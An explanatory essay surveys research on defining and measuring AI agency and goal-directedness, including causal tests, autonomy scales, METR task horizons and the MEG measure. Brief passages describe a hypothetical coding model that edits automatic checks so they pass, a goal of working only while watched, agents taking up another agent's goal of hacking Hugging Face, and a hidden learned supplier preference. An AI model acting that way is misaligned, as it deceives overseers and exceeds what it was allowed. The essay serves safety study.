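*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that researchers can test by experiment, in which an agent is a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

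Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. The researchers then put the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If it starts going left, the position of the cheese was one of its reasons for going right. They can also change the ice. If the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would do best to aim away from the cheese.

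Kenton and colleagues turn this procedure into algorithms that use the results of such experiments to identify which variables are an agent's decisions and which are the outcomes those decisions serve. The researchers prove that the method works under certain assumptions and give cases where it fails. For instance, if a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the method wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

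The thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep turning the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

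The definition probably separates the two chess programs that Bengio and colleagues describe, even if both play the same moves in ordinary chess. A program that searches will choose different moves once someone gives it new rules, because it works out the consequences afresh. A network that proposes a move immediately would go on playing ordinary chess until someone retrained it.

Language models are harder to classify. Their parameters also stay fixed after training, but a user can describe a change to them in plain words. Suppose a coding agent reads that the command it uses for testing now sends unfinished code to customers. If it stops using the command, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without retraining. A chat model can do something similar within a conversation, although it acts only by producing text. A researcher could tell it that the reader will do the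 opposite of whatever it recommends, and see whether the recommendation changes. A model might well pass some tests of this kind and fail others.

The definition can also reveal influence that designers have overlooked. A system that recommends articles may push readers towards extreme views, because extreme readers click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader, rather than actual clicks, and concluded that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers build the model. If they use past clicks, the model reflects how earlier readers reacted to recommendations. A change in how people react would then change the predictions and therefore the recommendations, so the system may still be influencing its readers in a goal-directed way.

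### Accounts that ask for more

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) states that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency in AI than those for human agency. Its own definition builds on the causal definition and requires a system to represent how actions relate to outcomes, which rules out the thermostat.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes a system's agency as a profile with five parts: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Three of these are also among Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. Acting for reasons is the most philosophical addition. A woman who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain acts for a reason, but damp weather merely causes a door to stick.

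van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would restrict the word further, to things that can act autonomously and that something can be "up to". In the everyday sense of that phrase, a good deal is up to a coding agent whose only instruction is to make a website faster. van Lier wants a meaning closer to the one philosophers use for people, which is a harder standard to meet.

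The table applies three of these accounts to the four examples.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine that searches | Chat model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Barely, since the wiring predicts it as well | Yes, it plays as if it wants to win | Partly | Yes, for most of a task |
| Kenton and colleagues' causal definition | No, unless its designers are included | Yes, if someone gives it the new rules | Sometimes, through what users tell it | Often, through the results of its own actions |
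| Dung's profile | Direct impact, but no planning | Planning towards a goal, but no impact beyond the game | Some planning, little direct impact | High on most parts; acting for reasons is disputed |

The accounts broadly agree on the thermostat and the coding agent. They differ most on the chat model, which can discuss almost any plan but doesn't carry any out.

### Agency as a matter of degree

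Dung's profile is one of several accounts that replace a yes-or-no question with a set of scales. Kenton and colleagues mention another, proposed by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2020. In Ngo's account, a goal-directed system has six traits. It is aware of itself as part of the world (self-awareness), considers sequences of actions (planning) and chooses among them by their outcomes (consequentialism). Its goals concern effects that are large or far away (scale), its parts work towards the same plan (coherence), and it changes the plan when circumstances change (flexibility). The chess engine plans and judges moves by their outcomes, but it has no self-awareness and its goals don't extend beyond the board. Kenton and colleagues say that Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind than they do, and that each trait is open to interpretation.

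The arguments about power-seeking depend on something closer to Ngo's stronger kind of agency. The mouse passes the causal test, but nobody worries that it will seize power, because it lacks the scale.

*The AI Agent Index* used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to decide which products and open-source systems to list at the end of 2024. A system had to have a meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chat model of the time. The index also left out tools that could do only a narrow kind of task, such as proposing fixes for reported problems in code. Breadth isn't one of the four characteristics, so they weren't enough by themselves to pick out the systems the researchers wanted to study. The index listed 67 systems, 50 of which specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer.

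Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score each system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including breadth, which they call generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity is higher when the system must break a goal into subgoals, balance them and put them in order. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which the system works well.

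The efficacy score depends on how much the system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, mediated by people who act on the system's outputs, or physical. A system with limited impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 through human intermediaries and 3 in the physical world. Each score is one point higher for intermediate impact and two points higher for comprehensive control. A system that can only observe its environment scores 0 in all three environments.

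| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The systems rank differently on different dimensions of their profiles. The Waymo car acts most independently and has the most direct effect on the world, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 handles far more subjects, but its users have to take any actions themselves. AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools because it plays whole games without human oversight, although people still start and end them.

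These scores are two researchers' judgements of systems that are now old, not test results. The efficacy scale also gives odd results. A thermostat has a small effect on a physical environment, so it should score 3, the same as Claude with tools and two points more than AlphaGo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as a first heuristic and accept that the weights may need to change. They also note that one model's profile can vary hugely with the tools it has, so the profile describes a deployed system more than a model.

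Their highest level of goal complexity is confusingly called "unbounded". It refers to a system that can generate its own goals without limit, which is different from a goal that always gives its holder reason to do more.

### The case against AI agency

Some authors think all these scales start from a mistake. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In his view, AI systems receive their intentions from outside and behave deterministically. A chat model gives different answers to the same question because its developers chose to include random numbers. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the company modifies it, as it would any other tool. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship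 between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) similarly argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within the rigid limits of objectives that people have programmed.

Rehak also has a political reason for his position. He argues that saying "the AI decided" distracts from the companies and authorities that built or bought the system and use it for their own purposes.

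Levine accepts the objection for calculators and compilers, but not for AI agents. He cites an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a person. Rehak could answer that people built all the agents and set them to work, so their purposes ultimately came from outside. But human purposes also come partly from genes, parents and employers. A soldier who follows orders is still an agent, even though someone else set the goal. The arguments about danger depend on whether a system now chooses its actions to achieve a goal, not on where the goal came from.

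Rehak's claim about internal representations is more open to evidence. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that face many versions of a decision, each with some change to how the environment works. If an agent chooses nearly as well as possible in every version, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the relevant part of the world from its choices alone. For example, an agent might have to choose between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which one works. The observer varies the probability of the condition and notes where the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must rate the two treatments equally, which gives the observer an equation relating its estimates of their effectiveness. As Levine says, the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the model exists inside the agent. But a system that adapts this well is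 harder to dismiss as following a fixed script.

None of this shows that AI systems are conscious or morally responsible, and Rehak may be right that they are neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deliberately define agency without requiring human-like mental states. Rehak's political point also holds, because calling a system an agent need not excuse its owner. Dog owners, for example, have to pay for damage their dogs do, even though the dogs choose where to run.

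### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, raise a different doubt. They start from four conditions a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that each depends on a choice the observer has to make.

The first condition is a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world. For a coding agent, the boundary could enclose only the language model, which turns text into text, or also the software that carries out its commands. Second, the system must be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to, but the answer depends on which causes the observer chooses to model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method depends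 on this choice. The third condition is a goal, which raises the problem of the broken thermostat. Finally, the system must adapt. Whether a fixed policy does so depends on whether adapting means giving a different output for a new input or changing the rule that produces the outputs.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to one. Kenton and colleagues give an example from a common type of reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action that the critic rates highest. It is accurate to describe the components separately as two agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to follow advice, or to describe the whole system as one agent that pursues reward. But a safety analyst who mixes up these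 descriptions by treating only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency depend on the observer's perspective rather than being an objective feature of a system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information instead. Class I systems only react. Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs affect their responses, but the rule for combining inputs stays fixed. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes that rule. Only Class III systems can be agents, but being in Class III doesn't guarantee agency.

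The proposal doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Kagan and colleagues put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which usually means the same thing, in Class II. A language model could also fit two classes. Its parameters are fixed after training, which suggests Class II, but if the system's boundary includes notes that it writes and later follows, its behaviour seems to change with its own activity.

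Their objection also points to a drawback of the frame-dependent view, but it doesn't show an error in the argument for it. Measurements that depend on a frame can still be objective. A passenger sitting on a moving train is stationary relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and anyone can measure both speeds. But physicists have precise rules for converting between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically or shown how to choose between them. For now, researchers who report how agentic a system is should say where they drew its boundary and what they counted as a goal.

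### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is easier to grade than agency as a whole, because it is how much a system does without human direction or approval. Scales of autonomy are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known descendant is the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to a car that can drive anywhere without a driver.

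*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver becomes involved only when the agent fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer can only watch the agent's activity and press an emergency stop. OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, is at the collaborator level, the coding agent Devin is at the approver level, and The AI Scientist, a system for automated research, is at the observer level.

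An agent's level of autonomy depends heavily on how someone sets up the system. A programmer can require confirmation for every command a coding agent runs and later remove that requirement, which increases the agent's autonomy without changing its abilities. The official level can also differ from what happens in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the problem of users who stop paying attention and give meaningless approvals. Someone who clicks "yes" to every request without reading it is officially an approver but is barely even observing.

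Rehak would prefer to call all such systems "automated", because people still determine the goals and rules. The dispute is partly about words, since engineers have long used "autonomous" for machines that have some choice in how they reach a goal. None of the five levels requires an agent to choose its own final goal.

### What a task horizon measures

The most widely cited measure of progress in AI agents is the task horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and find the length at which it succeeds about half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a skilled person four hours.

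METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Levine puts the doubling time at roughly seven months since 2019, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, and notes that growth has been faster recently. METR's January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, or about a 17-fold increase each year. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

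In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust.

How long a model can safely work alone depends on how reliable it needs to be, and may be much less than its 50% horizon. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task in each hour's worth of work. If it succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, it will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. A company that wants help with prototypes might accept a 50% success rate, but a hospital would care about the 99% figure.

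Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest task length, relative to human effort, as a rough measure of goal complexity. This is reasonable for measuring how complex a goal a system can achieve when someone assigns it, but it doesn't show what the system itself pursues. In Levine's words, task length tracks agency "without saying what a goal or a belief is". He points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and a test of how far it can fly would give the same result either way.

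The same is true of a coding task in which two models each receive a faulty program and a set of automatic checks. One model aims to make the program work, and the other aims only to make the checks pass. If repairing the program is the only way to pass, both repair it and get the same score, so their horizons are equal even though their aims differ. If they can also edit the checks, the second model may do that instead. To distinguish the models, researchers have to vary what each action would achieve and see which changes affect the model's choice, as Kenton and colleagues do with the mouse and the cheese.

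## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system organises its behaviour to bring about a particular outcome. Success at tasks is a poor guide to it, as the example of the two coding models with different aims showed. A system may also reach an outcome by luck, or pursue one that it lacks the skill to reach.

Researchers have proposed several better measures since 2024. Some test how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. Others compare the system's results with its abilities or look inside it for signs of a plan.

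### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Dennett thought we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, can smell whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves once.

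The researcher begins by choosing a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and then works out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A clumsy mouse may want cheese just as much as a perfect one, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average level of utility that a mouse could attain, and for each level they take the most random policy that attains it. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. In longer tasks, such policies choose an action more often the better its expected results, so they make mistakes that lose little utility more often than those that lose a lot.

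Finally, the researcher finds which of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and measures how much better it does than a guess that treats every action as equally likely. The formula is

MEG(π) = max over p of E_π [ Σ ( ln p(action | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, and p ranges over the most random policies for the chosen utility function. The sum covers all the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each one, and E_π is the average when the system follows π.

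Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.9, so the average logarithm is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33. A uniform guess gets ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The difference is

ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

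These numbers measure the strength of the evidence. At an average of 0.37 nats per choice, ten choices provide about 3.7 nats, so the mouse's record is typically about 40 times more probable under the cheese hypothesis than under random movement.

Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so scores from long and short tasks aren't directly comparable. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

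### When the utility function is unknown

Often nobody knows what a system might be pursuing. A company might suspect that its recommendation system is changing its users' tastes without knowing in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions and report the highest score any of them achieves. For the mouse, the class has only three members: liking cheese, disliking it and not caring. In larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and a program adjusts the network step by step to improve its predictions. This search can miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

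They tried both versions on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to get from one top corner to the other while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. With one goal square, an optimal policy scored 37.8 nats for the true reward. The score fell to 21.4 with two goal squares and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. More policies do well when the target is larger, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it.

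The search over unknown utility functions gave scores between 32 and 36 nats in all four cases. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the true reward did. The goal that best predicts a system's behavior may therefore be narrower than the one that shaped it. With one goal square, the best utility function found scored only 34.3 nats, while the true reward scored 37.8, so the search probably missed a better one.

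In another experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. When it did so on only 10% of steps, it scored 2.4 for the true reward, while the search still found a utility function that scored 26.1. Its score for the true reward was probably low because the predicted policies almost never make a disastrous mistake, whereas this agent is as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that pursues a goal most of the time could therefore score badly because it makes mistakes that the predicted policies rarely make.

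The researcher also has to decide which outcomes the utility function may depend on. If it could depend on the system's own actions, any fixed behaviour would perfectly achieve the goal of behaving that way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving those actions out, and they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. But if the researcher leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

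One of their theorems makes this problem less severe. Suppose a system's actions can affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer events. If the researcher allows every utility function over those events, the system's goal-directedness score for them will be at least as high as its score for the distant outcome. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow. A researcher might, for example, detect that an agent is accumulating money without knowing what it plans to buy. Outside a small grid, however, it is hard to ensure that the nearer events include every route to the distant outcome.

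### A measure that names no goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare different ways to generate policies, so they don't need to name a goal. The simplest is to pick a policy at random. Another is to pick a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. A third does the same, but with rewards in only a few places, which should favour policies that look far ahead. A policy counts as goal-directed if one of the reward-based methods is much more likely to produce it than a less purposeful method is.

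Nobody can list every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate many policies by two methods and train the classifier to guess which method produced each one. If the classifier assigns probability p to the more purposeful method, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). A probability of 90% gives a score of 9, and a probability of 50%, which means the classifier is completely uncertain, gives a score of 1.

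They tested this on 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue that a policy came from a reward function was that it rarely stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores also tended to keep more states within reach. Xu and Rivera welcome this result because it agrees with the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues.

The agreement may be a weakness, though. In the earlier example of two doors, the left door leads to A and the right door leads to a hub, from which the agent can go to B or C. There are four policies, because each policy specifies a door and a choice at the hub, even if the agent never gets there. Picking a policy at random gives each one a probability of 1/4. If we instead pick rewards at random and assume a far-sighted agent, each policy that goes right has a probability of 1/3, and each policy that goes left has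 a probability of 1/6. The scores are then 4/3 for going right and 2/3 for going left. An agent whose goal is A and who goes straight there scores lower than a random policy does on average. If A means being switched off, an agent whose goal is to be switched off gets a low score for goal-directedness, however firmly it pursues that goal.

Xu and Rivera also adapted the idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, with feedback on one random token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer, on ten tokens, or on all of them. They then trained a classifier on the copies' internal activity to tell them apart. On a different set of problems, the classifier ranked the copies in the right order, with those trained on one token as the most "sparse". This shows that a style of training can leave traces that carry over to new data, but it is weak evidence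 about goals, because a model that receives feedback on fewer tokens does not necessarily plan further ahead. Xu and Rivera describe this feedback as only an analogy to sparse rewards, and call for more testing.

### Separating effort from ability

MEG gives a clumsy but determined mouse a low score. Tom Everitt, who worked on MEG, later helped to develop a measure that allows for ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare the result a model gets with the result it could get if it used its full ability:

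goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model uses its full ability, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its ability.

The tasks use imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%, so it should measure each block several times and average the results. The researchers separately test how well the model can estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate thousands of towers by adding errors from that test to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seem tallest.

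Two blocks picked at random from five have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average total of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's towers would average 17.3 cm if it worked as carefully as it did in the separate test, but they actually average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

Another task gives the model the heights of the blocks and asks for two towers as close in height as possible, so the model has to think of many arrangements and compare them. In a harder version, the model also has to move the blocks, while the program replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with noisy measurement.

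Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most models fell short on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

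These results suggest that the score measures something other than ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their scores were lower. The ranking of models was also roughly the same on all four tasks, as we would expect from a good measure. When Everitt and colleagues encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built slightly better towers, but still fell well short of its estimated ability.

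All the tasks that Everitt and colleagues used involve blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains. Newer models have since replaced the eight they tested. They left out models designed to reason at length because those models often invented the program's replies. They also excluded runs that a model did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, which could hide some failures of persistence.

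The method also assumes that a model makes a full effort on the short tests. If it is careless on those too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score is ambiguous because it reflects only how fully the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that fully pursued that goal would score low because it put little effort into the blocks.

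### Combining behaviour with internal states

A model may also fail because it has misunderstood its surroundings. Someone who walks to the wrong station by mistake still wants to catch a train. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to allow for such errors by decoding what a model represents about its situation.

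The study used GPT-OSS-20B, whose internal activity outsiders can examine because OpenAI published its parameters. The model was given the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in full mazes.

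The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them (swapping rows and columns), or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This is reassuring, because a model that had only learned to move down and to the right would have done badly on many of the altered grids. The lack of significant differences doesn't prove that performance was identical, though.

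A useless key had more effect on the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, which the model picked up in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with its instructions.

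Reaching the key is a simple example of an aim that the task designers did not assign. A researcher who scored only progress towards the goal would see slightly less accurate navigation. To find the pattern, they would have to compare the errors with the key's position. Even then, the model may not have a lasting goal of reaching the key, since a habit of moving towards keys would look the same in these grids.

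Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode how the model represents the grid. Probes are small programs that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually located the agent and the goal to within two steps, but it was much less reliable about walls. On grids where this probe was 76% accurate, a simpler, linear probe was 39% accurate.

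On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the 58% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would count as correct even on a map with the goal in a random place. The real grid also accounts for the model's moves better than the single most likely decoded map does. The decoded maps do better than the real grid only when the researchers allow several possible positions for the agent and the goal.

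Other probes tested for plans. After the model had reasoned about the grid, one probe correctly predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. So the model's activity contains some information about moves it hasn't yet made.

It is less clear whether the model uses this information. The researchers altered its internal activity to represent a different position for the agent or the goal. Its moves changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. A probe can find information that plays little part in a model's decisions.

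### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their examples are edge cases for MEG. In a room with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so MEG gives a mouse a score of zero whether it searches hard or wanders. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score here, so the mouse is in a sense as goal-directed as it could be. This is a serious problem only if the score describes the mouse's desires. If the score measures evidence, zero is correct, because the mouse's movements in a room without cheese cannot show whether it likes cheese.

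Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want to eat that piece, eat any cheese, end its hunger, or stop another mouse from eating. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by offering bread as well, but finer distinctions always remain. Goals that recommend the same actions in every tested situation get the same MEG score, even if they would lead to very different behavior elsewhere. For a coding agent, the difference between "make the program work" and "make the program work while someone is checking" could matter a great deal.

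Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a second mouse. Each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Existing methods can handle such cases in principle, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The studies above mostly avoid this problem by putting one agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. The markets and offices where companies use AI agents do react strategically.

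Examining a system's internals also has limits as a way to measure goal-directedness. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse could reliably find cheese while representing only something yellow, if cheese is the only yellow thing around.

To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to identify each network's task from its parameters. The probes did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect goals to be easy to read, but it doesn't refute the work of Arghal and colleagues, who studied a model's activity while it was choosing actions. A network that sorts points into two groups doesn't choose anything for its effects, so it is a doubtful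 example of a system with a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well the observer's model fits the system. They would rather study how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, but accept that existing measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their view is close to that of Abel and colleagues, who hold that agency depends on a reference frame. The reply to both is that once researchers have fixed the utility function, the environment and the possible actions, anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same answer.

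### What past behaviour leaves open

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this even when the agent always chooses what it believes will be best, it has learned the true effects of its actions in its usual environment, and the observer can see both its choices and how well they turn out.

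Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In a new group of patients, another drug holds blood pressure at one level. The AI might have either of two models of the disease. Both exactly match everything that has happened to ordinary patients, but they make opposite predictions for the new group.

| Patients | Success with A | Success with B | Treatment the AI would choose |
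|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| New group, according to one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New group, according to the other | 80% | 40% | A |

No record of the AI's treatment of ordinary patients can show which model it has, however long the record is.

The data do narrow the possibilities. Without the data, the AI's estimate of how much better B is than A for the new group could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. The results of Bellot and colleagues narrow this to between −40 and +80. The range is still 120 points wide because only 40% of ordinary patients already had the blood pressure that the new drug produces. In this example, the width is 200 points multiplied by the share of patients who did not have that blood pressure, which is 60%. If 90% had already had it, the width would be 20 points, and the observer could often rule out one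 of the treatments.

Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range further, which fits Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents that face many versions of a decision. But if the agent knows only that its environment has changed, and nobody knows how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also consider the case where the observer doesn't know the AI's goal, because the AI has learned one of its own that only tends to agree with the measured goal. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the observer can learn nothing from observations of the measured goal about what the AI will do in the new setting. Suppose instead that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's private measure. The range for the medical example then becomes −64 to +82 points. This is wider than when the goal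 was known, but the observer can still learn something from past behaviour.

This seriously limits tests that only watch a system do its normal work, because they can miss goal misgeneralisation. The theorems show that more observations of the same kind may add nothing without other information. Inference is still possible in many cases, because engineers can often put a system in new situations or learn something about how it works.

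### A goal nobody has guessed

Suppose an AI system buys office supplies for a company. Its instructions are to get the lowest price, but training has left it with a preference for one supplier, and nobody suspects this. That supplier is usually the cheapest.

If the researchers use MEG with a utility function based on price, the system will score well, because the wish to save money predicts most of its purchases. When the supplier raises its prices, the score will fall, and the system may look careless. A search over unknown utility functions could discover the system's preference for the supplier if the recorded outcomes include the supplier's name, but not if they include only prices and delivery times. However, the researchers could detect the pattern in the system's purchases without first guessing why it likes the supplier.

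Xu and Rivera's classifier might classify the purchases as the result of some kind of optimisation, even if nobody had thought of suppliers. That could be a useful warning, but it wouldn't identify what the system was optimising. The rating would also depend on whether the system resembled the classifier's training examples, and a preference for one familiar supplier might be rated less goal-directed than a habit of keeping many suppliers available.

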